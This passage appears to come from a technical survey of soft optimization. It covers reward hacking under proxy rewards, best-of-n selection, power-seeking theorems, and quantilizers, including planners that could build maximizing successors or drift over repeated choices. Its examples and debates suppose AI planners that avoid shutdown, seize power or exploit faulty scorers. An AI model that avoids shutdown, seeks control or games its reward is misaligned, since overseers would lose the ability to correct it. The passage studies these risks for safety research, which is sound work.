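Any of the limits was far better than none. Limiting drift in situations as well as actions helped in all four tasks where the two ways of measuring differ, most of all with blood sugar. Switching from KL to χ² mattered less. It made no consistent difference when the limit covered only actions, and its gain of 0.13 points in the chatbot task was smaller than the standard deviation of the KL results between runs, which was 0.27. The chatbot has only one column for each kind of limit because the two ways of measuring are the same when a system gives a single reply.

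Each figure is for the strength of limit that gave the best true reward, which a developer would not be able to observe. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticize this and suggest preparing for the worst case. They consider every possible true reward with the assumed correlation to the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. Their guarantee, in the same units, is

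true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the example with a correlation of 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain for the top half from 0.25 to 0.28 and reduces the possible loss for the top 1 percent from 4.1 to 3.6. The softer draw, from the top half, is still the only one with a guaranteed improvement.

Liu and colleagues also found a practical fault in the earlier method, which estimates density ratios with a second network. Because that network had been trained too little, policies had visited situations that the base policy never reached. Training it longer greatly reduced those visits. On versions of the same tasks, the new method was competitive with the old one on true reward and had better worst-case results, which is unsurprising because it optimizes the worst case. The new method requires a value for r, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. Liu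 and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for blood sugar.

### Sampling more without selecting harder

Similar limits can apply without further training, when a reward model picks the best of n sampled replies. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) calculate how much true reward this best-of-n method loses compared with a policy that favours the base model's best replies. A larger n makes the sample more likely to contain an excellent reply, but the reward model's average error on the chosen reply can grow to √n × ε, where ε is its root-mean-square error over the base model's replies. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, this error can reach 0.1 with 100 samples and 1, the whole range, with 10,000.

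The loss provably grows at about this rate in some cases. Even with the ideal n, the worst-case loss of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. Making the error a thousand times smaller would therefore reduce the loss a hundredfold with best-of-n and a thousandfold with the best method. Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method if the better policy never makes a reply much more likely than the base model does.

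The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose is called inference-time pessimism. It picks reply x with probability

p(x) = b(x) × max(0, s(x) − λ) / β,

where β sets the softness and λ is whatever cut-off makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule maximizes the average score minus β/2 times χ². Above the cut-off, the density ratio rises in a straight line with the score. A quantilizer's ratio is flat there, while softmax's rises exponentially at every score. Suppose scores can run from 0 to 1, and a rule has to guarantee, for any distribution of scores in that range, that no reply becomes more than 100 times as likely. This rule then needs a β of about 0.01. If the scores turn out to be evenly spread, its choice averages 0.95, between the 0.79 of softmax and the 0.995 of the quantilizer in the earlier comparison.

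Like softmax, the rule needs scores with a limited range. To keep the boy's chance of scribbling on the blackboard at 1 percent, β would have to be about 1,000. He would then be only 0.1 percent more likely to choose a plan scoring 9 than one scoring 8, although that is still a thousand times his preference under softmax.

In practice, the program draws n replies, uses their scores to estimate λ, then goes through the replies and accepts each with a probability proportional to its density ratio. Drawing more samples approximates the same soft rule more closely, so it does not weaken the guarantee. In best-of-n, by contrast, n controls both how widely the program searches and how hard it selects. The number of samples needed to approximate softmax with the same accept-or-reject procedure can grow exponentially as the temperature falls.

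Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school and college mathematics and on chemistry, with 8,192 samples per question. These are the results for a language model called Mistral-7B on school mathematics, as changes in accuracy relative to a single ordinary reply:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −12.1% | +4.2% |
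| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM, 8 billion | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weakest reward model, taking the top-scoring reply was worse than not selecting at all, and the soft rule turned the loss into a small gain. With the strongest, softening lowered the result by about 10 points. Other language models showed a similar pattern, though many differences were not statistically significant. The comparison favours pessimism, because each figure uses the best β but a fixed n. When the experimenters tuned n too, the methods did about equally well. They suggest that the methods performed alike because the answers were simply right or wrong, and that the methods might differ on work scored by degree, such as written proofs.

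### Finding the right amount of softness

Another option is soft best-of-n, which draws a large sample of n replies and softens only the choice among them, picking one by softmax. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, a procedure for setting the temperature, or n in ordinary best-of-n. It uses a set of replies for which the developer has both proxy and true scores. At the best temperature, the true score and the proxy's percentile are uncorrelated among the replies selected. Harder selection would help if the correlation were positive, and softer selection would help if it were negative.

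In the first test, a language model wrote 60,000 replies to one prompt, and the experimenters altered the scores so that true value fell as the proxy rose among the highest-scoring replies. Even when this affected only the top 5 percent, soft best-of-n at the right temperature got about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

The second test used reward models with only 44 million parameters, trained partly on wrong labels, as proxies, and a much stronger reward model to measure true value. Each prompt had 12,600 replies. In some runs the true score rose and then fell as n grew, and the right temperature kept it at its peak. In others the proxy conflicted with true value throughout, and the best setting was to ignore the proxy scores completely.

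A smaller n reaches a similar peak, so softening is mostly useful here for making a large sample safe. Softening also requires some true scores, which the paper suggests getting once from a stronger model that would be too expensive to use on every reply. This is reasonable for chat, but a plan that the stronger model also scores too highly would pass the calibration.

None of these studies tested current coding models or agents. They used versions of GPT-3 and small open models, and in nearly every test the model only had to write a single reply. An agent that edits files or uses tools takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between limiting actions and limiting situations to start mattering once language models work this way. In their blood sugar task, which has this structure, limiting actions alone did not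 improve on the base policy.

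## Power-seeking under softer choice rules

Softer choice rules are meant to keep a planner away from plans whose scores are wrong. They may do less about power-seeking, which means choosing actions, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, that keep more future outcomes within the planner's reach. Power is useful for most goals, so a power-seeking plan can score well because it would achieve what the scorer measures. Many plans that are only good enough may need power too.

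Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim that covers argmax and all the main softened rules. An earlier theorem by Turner and other colleagues (2021) covered only agents that choose optimally.

### Three ways for a game to end

In Turner and Tadepalli's example, the video-game character Pac-Man has a ghost just to his left. If he goes left, the ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game at either a cherry or an apple. Suppose death, the cherry and the apple are the only possible outcomes, and the agent controlling him values one at 10, one at 5 and one at 0. There are six ways to assign those values. The last three columns of the table give Pac-Man's chance of survival under three choice rules.

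| Cherry | Apple | Death | Argmax | Softmax, temperature 1 | Random draw from outcomes worth at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |

With argmax, Pac-Man survives in four of the six cases, because either of two fruits can be the best outcome. Softmax favours survival in the same four cases. A rule that always picked the worst outcome would also lead to survival in four cases, but a different four.

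Turner and Tadepalli write that every rule they tabulate strictly favours survival in two thirds of the assignments, but the threshold rule does so only in the two of six where death is worth 0. The other four are ties. Their theorem still holds, because it ignores ties and requires only that at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death, and none favour death here.

Averaged over the six assignments, the chance of survival is two in three under all of these rules. This is because a rule that always picks an outcome, and bases its choice only on the values, picks each of the three outcomes equally often over the six assignments. Softening can change the chance of survival under individual assignments, but not the average.

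### Why the larger set wins

The proof for Pac-Man works by swapping the values of outcomes. Suppose the agent is more likely to die than to survive under some assignment of values. Swapping the values of death and the cherry also swaps their probabilities, so the cherry becomes more likely than death and the agent favours survival. Swapping death with the apple instead gives another assignment that favours survival. These two assignments differ because each makes a different fruit the most likely outcome, and each comes from only one starting assignment. So at least two assignments favour survival for every one that favours death.

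Proposition A.11 in Turner and Tadepalli's paper extends this to larger sets. One set of outcomes contains a copy of another if swapping some outcomes in pairs turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The swaps must leave the full list of options unchanged, and the swaps that produce each copy must leave the other copies in place. If the larger set contains n such copies, at least n times as many reassignments of value favour the larger set as favour the smaller. For example, if staying alive offered 500 such copies of what dying offers, at least 500 times as many reassignments would favour staying alive.

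The proposition holds for softmax at any temperature, for a random draw from the options above any threshold, and for taking the best of k options drawn uniformly. It also holds for a quantilizer with any q, if the base distribution is uniform over the options. A related theorem covers every rule whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities. Here a satisficer tends to keep its options open without changing itself, whereas Armstrong worried that it might turn itself into a maximizer.

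Turner and Tadepalli call the underlying property retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing its goal parameter can move its choice from the first set to the second. The parameter need not be a utility function. For example, an agent with a six-position dial that chooses death at position 1 and survival at the other five is retargetable from death to survival, but an agent that chooses death at every setting is not.

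### Random destinations and random steering

A random choice among outcomes also satisfies the theorem, since Pac-Man then survives two times in three whatever the values are. Choosing an outcome at random includes finding a way to reach it, unlike pressing buttons at random, which soon gets Pac-Man killed. Turner and Tadepalli liken the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random.

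They illustrate the difference with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game about exploring a temple. The explorer can reach far more screens after 1,000 steps if he leaves the first room than if he stays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 percent of the reachable screens require leaving, and that leaving takes 20 particular moves in a row, with five options for each. An agent that picks a final screen at random and goes there leaves the room 99 percent of the time. An agent that picks 20 moves at random gets out about once in 95 trillion attempts.

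The theorem can even imply a tendency towards death if the agent values actions instead of outcomes. Suppose the explorer has five possible actions, and all except climbing down a ladder are fatal. At least four times as many reassignments of value among these actions favour the four fatal ones as favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli regard this kind of retargetability as less concerning and less useful in practice.

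An agent also has to be able to reach the outcomes. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, could not learn to leave the game's first room, so changing its reward could not redirect it to another room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, explores much better and is probably far more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable agents to be more retargetable in general, because people want systems that they can direct at many different tasks. In 2022 they thought that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because agents could not learn the long sequences of actions that real-world power-seeking requires. That reason weakens as agents become able to handle longer tasks.

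### When softening helps and when it hurts

A designer cares less about the average over all assignments than about the values a planner actually has. Let "death" in the table stand for accepting shutdown, and suppose the designers have made shutdown the best outcome, with a value of 10. The planner then accepts shutdown every time under argmax, 99.3 percent of the time under softmax, and only half the time under the threshold rule.

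This effect grows with the number of alternatives. If 999 outcomes, each worth 5, require avoiding shutdown, argmax still always accepts shutdown. Softening the choice makes this well-designed planner much worse, because softmax at temperature 1 accepts shutdown only 13 percent of the time, and a random draw from outcomes worth at least 3 accepts it only 0.1 percent of the time.

Softening helps when few alternatives score well. If shutdown scores 5, one alternative scores 10 and the other 998 score 0, argmax never chooses shutdown, while the threshold rule chooses it half the time. The effect of softening depends on how many acceptable outcomes require power.

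The proof no longer works when the base distribution resembles human behaviour, because swapping the values of two outcomes does not change how often people bring them about. Suppose that one of 1,000 outcomes leaves people in control and the other 999 require the agent to take control first. People aim for the first outcome 99.9 percent of the time, and the other 999 share the remaining 0.1 percent equally. The table gives a quantilizer's chance of taking control, averaged over all possible rankings of the outcomes.

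| Base distribution | q | Lowest chance | Average chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over outcomes | 10% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Human-like | 10% | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Human-like | 0.1% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Human-like | 0.01% | 0% | 95% | 100% |

With q at 10 percent, the uniform and human-like distributions lead to nearly opposite behaviour. With the human-like base, the planner's chance of taking control is at most 1 percent under any ranking, so changing its goals cannot retarget it towards taking control. It becomes retargetable again once q falls below 0.2 percent, because some rankings then make taking control more likely than not. Softmax over the same base has a similar limit if scores are bounded. If the density ratio is at most 100, the chance of taking control is at most 10 percent.

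The drawback is that scores cannot easily steer such a planner towards rare good outcomes either. Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests that a planner's usefulness and its tendency to seek power may both come from being easy to redirect. A human-like base distribution gives up some usefulness to reduce power-seeking.

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

The theorem counts reassignments without weighting them by how likely each one is. If 999 of every 1,000 reassignments favour taking control, but the design process produces one of the others 99 percent of the time, the theorem still holds, but only 1 percent of the resulting planners favour taking control.

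Turner came to think his own theorems had been misleading. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites his two papers on power-seeking as examples. He draws on a comparison by the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who consider a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to new sums, because the examples do not constrain its answers to other sums. Based on a count of functions, we would therefore expect the network to fail on new sums, but in practice networks learn to add because training strongly favours some functions over others.

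A better argument would be based on the share of the network's possible parameter settings that leads to each kind of behaviour, which Turner considers much harder to work out than the number of functions. His essay is mainly about the claim that language models will develop hidden goals even if nobody trains them to pursue goals. He still worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. In the discussion below the essay, he agreed that training a model for a very long time to achieve outcomes could be a very bad idea, because it might well produce an agent with broad goals.

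The comparison with addition is less damaging when a planner has an explicit scorer, as all the planners in Turner and Tadepalli's proposition do. We then know that the planner chooses by numerical value, but not how the scorer came to assign those values.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, when what matters is which designs people will actually choose. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds an example from his own life. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of ways to reassign the values that favour crime, without making him more likely to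 commit a crime.

He also argues that AI systems can learn such values. He told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence of what a model learns from human text, but the model was answering a question, not searching through a huge number of plans for the one with the highest score. A good scorer is most likely to fail in that kind of search.

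A defender of the theorem can reply that the count indicates how much the design process has to get right. If 999 of every 1,000 reassignments favour power, choosing one of the others takes about 10 bits of information about what people want. A training set contains far more information than that, so the ratio alone is weak evidence of danger, although the training process still has to supply the right 10 bits.

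The ratio also depends on how one divides the world into outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. Thorstad suggests that either designers could avoid the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would regard its states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

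The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. If the game distinguished ten ways to die, and the agent could value each differently, at least five times as many reassignments would favour death as would favour the two fruits. One can reply that people mostly give AI systems goals about the outside world, where an active agent can make many more differences that matter to those goals than one that counts sheep. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what the agent wants, and the counting argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

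### What kind of power, and how much

Pac-Man keeps his options open without taking anything from anyone, so an argument that AI systems will disempower humanity needs a stronger claim. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some instrumental goal so far that success would permanently disempower people. But an agent can find power useful and still care too much about other things to seek it by any means. Thorstad observes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world.

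Keeping options open may not favour survival. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent called Sia whose desires are sampled randomly from all possible desires. He finds that she would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that allow more choices later. In one example, one prize becomes available each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. She will probably pass up the first prize, because she is unlikely to prefer it to all the later ones.

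The same bias can lead Sia to risk her life. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six and otherwise offers her the same choice again. If she can commit to a plan in advance, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to choose either.

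Gallow assumes that how much Sia values one possible world is independent of how much she values another. This is doubtful, since most goals would give similar worlds similar values. He also finds that Sia would often tend to preserve her existing desires, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

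In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim against Gallow and against Thorstad's 2024 paper. He describes a position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about from it. If one position offers everything another does and more, an expected-utility maximizer with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might when extra money helps with any goal, the agent is almost certain to choose the first position and would accept some risk to get there.

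However, real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent and leave the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the others equally would prefer the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome would prefer the second, because it can give that outcome a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent. So which position a random agent is more likely to prefer depends on which kind of goal is more common.

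Power over outcomes does not have to come at other people's expense either. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends all like the same pizza toppings and would accept any order that one of them suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power tends to limit another's.

Tarsney thinks the case for expecting power-seeking is strongest when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent's goals are. The case is weaker in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

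His agents always maximize expected utility, and a softened planner would treat the risks differently. Suppose a planner can settle for a result worth 0.5 or try to seize power, which is worth 0.9 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Argmax always tries when the chance of failure is below 44 percent. If that chance is 40 percent, softmax at temperature 0.2 tries 55 percent of the time, while argmax always tries. If the chance of failure is 50 percent, argmax never tries, but softmax does so 44 percent of the time.

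A human-like base distribution gives better protection against extreme power-seeking than against the everyday kind. People often seek a little more power, such as by asking for a larger budget, but very rarely try to take over a country. Suppose 10 percent of the plans in the base distribution include a request for a larger budget and one in a million includes an attempted takeover. A 10-percent quantilizer might ask for the larger budget every time, but it would attempt a takeover at most once in 100,000 choices on average.

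## Repeated choices and successor systems

An agent that works for years may make more than 100,000 choices. If it attempts a takeover in one of every 100,000 choices on average, the chance of at least one attempt over 100,000 independent choices could reach 63 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the people it imitates. This calculation assumes that each choice is either disastrous by itself or harmless. Some disasters consist of many steps that would not cause concern individually, and in those cases a planner can soften its choice at every step and still optimize strongly over the whole task.

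### Ten ordinary days

Suppose a planner trades shares. Human traders sell a particular share heavily on one day in ten, independently each day, and this does no harm. Ten days of heavy selling in a row would crash the market, but under the human base distribution, the chance of this over any given ten days is only one in 10 billion. Suppose the scorer overrates heavy selling and ranks it first every day.

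A planner that quantilizes each day's action at q = 10 percent will sell heavily every day, and so be certain to crash the market, because heavy selling makes up exactly the top tenth of the base distribution. It applies 3.3 bits of selection each day, or 33 bits over ten days. If the planner instead ranks complete ten-day plans and draws from the top 10 percent, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the chance of a crash is at most one in a billion.

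Quantilizing each day separately can match that guarantee only if q is about 79 percent, since 0.794¹⁰ ≈ 0.1, and the planner then gives up much of the benefit. The last column below shows how far the average ten-day total exceeds the base distribution's, in standard deviations of one day's score, assuming that daily scores are independent and normally distributed.

| Rule | Highest possible chance of a crash | Gain in total score |
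|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 in 10 billion | 0 |
| Each day at q = 10% | 100% | 17.5 |
| Each day at q = 79.4% | 1 in a billion | 3.6 |
| Whole plan at q = 10% | 1 in a billion | 5.5 |

MIRI notes that Taylor's paper shows ordinary quantilizers behaving poorly in repeated games. Taylor extended her bound to repeated choices by assuming that costs are independent across steps. The total hidden cost is then a sum, c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + …, in which each term depends only on that step's action. The 1/q bound holds for each term, so it holds for the total.

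Brokers' fees fit this assumption, but a crash does not. A cautious designer could count each day of heavy selling as a tenth of a crash, which never understates the harm and makes the total a sum of daily amounts. But the average harm under the base distribution would then be 0.1 crashes, and the bound at q = 10 percent would be one whole crash, so it would not rule out even a certain crash.

### Choosing a whole policy

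A planner can rely on a weaker assumption if it chooses its policy for the whole task at once. Vanessa Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, completed a method for choosing such a policy in a finite Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states and actions and known probabilities for where each action leads. The agent may return to a state it has left, unlike the agents in the SatisfIA project.

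Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown penalty P(s), which is never negative. All the designer knows about the penalties is that they average at most 1 under a reference policy, such as a human's. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case average of R − ηP, where η sets how much the penalties matter. Let Z(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same share under the reference policy. The worst penalty falls entirely on the state whose share has grown most, so the agent maximizes

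average reward − η × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)).

The second term is η times the highest density ratio, measured over states instead of plans. If the rewards overrate states by an average of η under the reference policy, the maximum is a lower bound on the true average reward.

Suppose human traders spend 99 percent of their time in a market that scores 0.5 and 1 percent in one that scores 1, and the agent can divide its time freely. Moving entirely to the second market makes the agent's share of time there 100 times the human share. With η at 0.001, this reduces the guaranteed score by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, to 0.9. With η at 0.01, every extra visit to the second market lowers the guaranteed score, so the agent keeps to the human proportions.

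Real agents usually have less freedom because they have to pass through some states to reach others, so the best policy is no longer simply a draw from some top fraction. Kosoy proved that a best policy still exists. If rewards lose a fixed proportion of their weight with each step of delay, the policy need only depend on the current state, as with ordinary maximization, but it may have to randomize.

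She first showed how to approximate this policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The follow-up finds it exactly by linear programming, a standard way to maximize a quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints make those shares consistent with how the agent can move, and keep it out of states that the reference policy never visits. The solution gives how often to take each action in each state. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing in this setting.

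The method protects against a crash only if the states record enough of the past. If the designer knows that runs of heavy selling matter, eleven states are enough, one for each run length from zero to ten. A designer who did not know which patterns were dangerous would have to keep the whole record, and 30 days of yes-or-no choices have about a billion possible histories. The method runs in polynomial time in the number of states, but here that number doubles every day, so the computation can still become impractical. The method also needs a correct model of where each action leads.

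### Drawing a plan piece by piece

Ranking complete plans is impractical for long tasks, and an agent has to react to events as they happen. Jeremy Gillen, whose planner sets its softness from its measured error, proposed keeping one softened distribution over whole plans but sampling from it one action at a time. The planner draws the first action according to its probability across all the softened plans. It draws each later action according to its probability among the plans that begin with the actions already drawn.

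In the trading example, suppose a plan's score is the number of heavy-selling days. The top 10 percent then consists of all plans with three or more such days and some with two. The planner sells heavily on the first day with probability 28 percent. If it does, the probability for the second day falls to 22 percent. After three heavy days, the plan is in the top 10 percent whatever follows, so the planner returns to the human rate of 10 percent for the remaining days. The chance of ten heavy days in a row is still one in a billion. A planner that quantilizes each day separately doesn't account for the selection it has already applied.

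A planner can choose the pieces of a plan out of chronological order. Gillen suggests that it might start from the goal, work out what the intermediate stages require, and then fill those in. The method amounts to quantilizing two actions separately when their costs are independent, and quantilizing them as a pair otherwise.

One critic replied that exact factorizations of this kind are rare. To find the first action's probability, the planner has to add up the probabilities of every softened plan that begins with it. Ten days of trading have only 1,024 plans, but the coffee robot had 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so a real planner would have to estimate these probabilities, and the errors multiply. If it overstates the chance of each step in a harmful sequence by a fifth, a ten-step sequence becomes about six times too likely and a hundred-step sequence about 83 million times. Gillen thinks a hand-built version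 is plausible at low to medium levels of optimization, and expects that stronger planners would have to learn the method.

### Whether a soft agent stays soft

An agent that can write software may also change its own choice rule or build another system to do its task. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent design "tiles" if agents of that design tend to produce successors of the same design, and they doubt that quantilizers do. A quantilizer ranks plans by score, and this ranking gives no special weight to preserving its choice rule. One of its highest-scoring plans could be to hand the task to a maximizer.

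They also note that existing proofs about agents trusting their future selves cover only certain kinds of agent, such as satisficers with a fixed threshold. Armstrong's argument that satisficers may become maximizers can therefore hold even if some satisficers provably have reason to trust successors like themselves.

Taylor's reply to the worry about delegation relies on the base distribution. MIRI says that maximizing, though it may be a good way to satisfice, isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people almost never hand a task to a powerful maximizer, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will rarely do so, however well that plan scores.

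This answers Demski and Garrabrant only for some base distributions. If one human plan in 20 gave the job to a program that maximizes a number, a 10-percent quantilizer might do so half the time. Most such programs, such as route planners, are harmless, so the relevant rate is how often human plans use powerful ones with unreliable scorers. That rate may rise as such programs become common. The reply also applies only to planners that quantilize whole plans. Building a maximizer involves writing code, testing it, and giving it data and access to other systems, and programmers do each of these every week. A planner that quantilizes each step separately could end up with a maximizer, just as the trader ended up with a crash.

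Gillen defends the quantilizer more generally. He argues that if a plan builds a very harmful optimizer, either the plan is very rare under the base distribution or the designers were wrong about the distribution's average harm. A valid bound on that average therefore also protects against bad successors. But he considers getting such a bound the hard part, because under simple base distributions most of the highest-scoring plans may build an optimizer, as in the earlier counting argument.

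### Giving the agent a reason to randomize

A quantilizer that only follows a sampling rule has no reason of its own to keep that rule. One could instead try to design an agent for which random choice is best by its own standards. Alex Appel's *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023) starts from the obstacle that an agent with an ordinary utility function never prefers a mixture of options to the best option in it, since an average cannot exceed the highest value being averaged. Such an agent gains by removing any randomness that sometimes leads it to worse options.

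Appel replaces the single utility function with a set of them and judges each way of randomizing by the lowest average utility that any function in the set gives it. He calls this standard an infrafunction. It yields a quantilizer when the set contains every utility function whose average distance from the proxy score, under the base distribution, is at most some small ε. This set fits an agent that believes its scorer is faulty and knows the faults are small on average, but cannot find out where they are.

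For example, suppose plans A and B both score 1, each has a base probability of one half, and ε is 0.2. If the agent always picks A, all the error may be in A's score, and A's true value may be only 0.6. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the average true value is at least 0.8 wherever the error lies. The agent would therefore lose by giving up the coin or by handing the task to a maximizer that always picks the same plan, since either would lower the worst-case average from 0.8 to 0.6.

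Suppose the coin comes up A. An agent that now ignored the other outcome would calculate that A guarantees only 0.6 while another toss would guarantee 0.8, so it would keep tossing. Appel's solution is an update rule that still counts what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Under this rule, sticking with A keeps the overall guarantee at 0.8. Switching to B would mean choosing B whichever way the coin fell, which would lower the guarantee to 0.6, and a second toss would lower it to 0.7.

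Appel proves that an agent that updates this way always does at least as well, by its original standard, as it would by adopting any other utility function or infrafunction. This answers the claim that self-improving agents must stop randomizing. However, the agent has to keep track of its behaviour in situations that never occurred, which Appel calls undesirable.

The same theorem covers other soft rules. If the agent knows a limit on the root-mean-square error instead of the average error, the best density ratio rises linearly above a cut-off. Huang and colleagues later used this shape for language models. If the agent knows a limit on the largest error, it should use argmax over the plans that the base distribution allows. Appel did not know which errors would justify softmax, though the adversary that Brekelmans and colleagues describe seems to supply an answer.

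In the discussion below the post, Gillen objected that the proof hides most of the difficulty in ε. Following its rule does not help the agent if its scorer's average error is larger than the agent estimates. Another participant pointed out that people may ordinarily build successor agents. If the base distribution contained equal numbers of soft and hard successors, the participant saw no reason for a quantilizer to choose the soft ones.

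Gillen suggested making the worst case harsher in unfamiliar situations, so that a plan to build a strange new optimizer would look bad because it leads to such situations. But he noted that an agent that judges whole histories by this standard has an incentive to stop people from bringing about anything unfamiliar.

### Quantilizers that choose quantilizers

If designers can't specify a good base distribution or a good scorer, they might let softly chosen AI systems improve both. *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) describes a way to do this with question-answering systems. People supply an initial base distribution over such systems and an initial scorer, and a quantilizer picks from the top-scoring systems. The procedure then samples two of the resulting systems. One proposes a safer base distribution for the next round, the other proposes a better scorer, and the procedure quantilizes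 again using both. The process repeats until another round would change nothing. No system scores itself, and people's direct feedback always shapes the first round.

Successor systems are attractive because they could understand feedback better than the first scorer did. For instance, they might not take a sarcastic comment literally. But Demski points out that repeated quantilizing can loosen the bound on risk without limit. If one system in a million is catastrophic, q is 10 percent, and each round draws from the last round's results, the bound reaches 100 percent after six rounds.

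Each round might instead make the next one safer. If the risk were at most one in 100,000 in the first round and halved every round after that, the total over any number of rounds would stay below one in 50,000. Demski suggests a requirement of this kind but doesn't know how to show that a real system would meet it. The requirement is demanding. With q at 10 percent, halving the bound takes a new base distribution whose risk is at most one-twentieth of the previous round's bound. The previous round's systems would also judge whether the new distribution was that safe, and a single misjudgement of risk could itself be catastrophic.

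Errors in values may spread in the same way. A poor scorer selects a poor system, which proposes the next scorer or base distribution, and nothing in the procedure reliably corrects the mistake. Demski thinks there may be many sets of wrong values that are just as coherent as the right ones, so a random draw could be more likely to select one of them than the right values.

He considers proposing only small changes to a system that already works well. But even a small change can be dangerous, because a system could keep its current scorer almost unchanged while coming to prefer a reversed one for its successor. By the end of the post, he suspects that quantilizers are the wrong starting point for the project.

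### The temptation to lower q

Even if the agent never changes its own choice rule, its operators can change it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the accepted level of risk to a knob that seems to improve performance when turned up, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The earlier example, in which 0.01 percent of base plans are harmful and each loses 50, shows why operators might keep turning it up.

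| q | Average score | Chance that 100 trial tasks include no harmful plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.975 | 82% | 0.875 |
| 2% | 0.99 | 61% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 37% | 0.495 |

The average score rises at every step, while the average true value falls because of harm. Down to 2 percent, a trial of 100 tasks will more likely than not look like an improvement in true value, because most such trials don't contain that harm.

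Operators can also effectively lower q without changing the setting. If they dislike the plan that a 10-percent quantilizer draws, they may run it again. Running it ten times and keeping the highest-scoring plan raises the cap on density ratios from 10 to 100, which is the cap for a 1-percent quantilizer.

Gillen accepts that his version limits what an AI can do and that people will be tempted to bypass the limit. A commenter on his proposal worried that each extra bit of optimization would do little visible harm, so people would recognize the dangerous level only after passing it, and concluded that developers would have to agree on limits. Gillen replied that a q calculated from the scorer's measured error is somewhat less tempting to change than one picked by hand. It at least gives an operator who wants a lower q a specific first step, which is to measure a smaller error.
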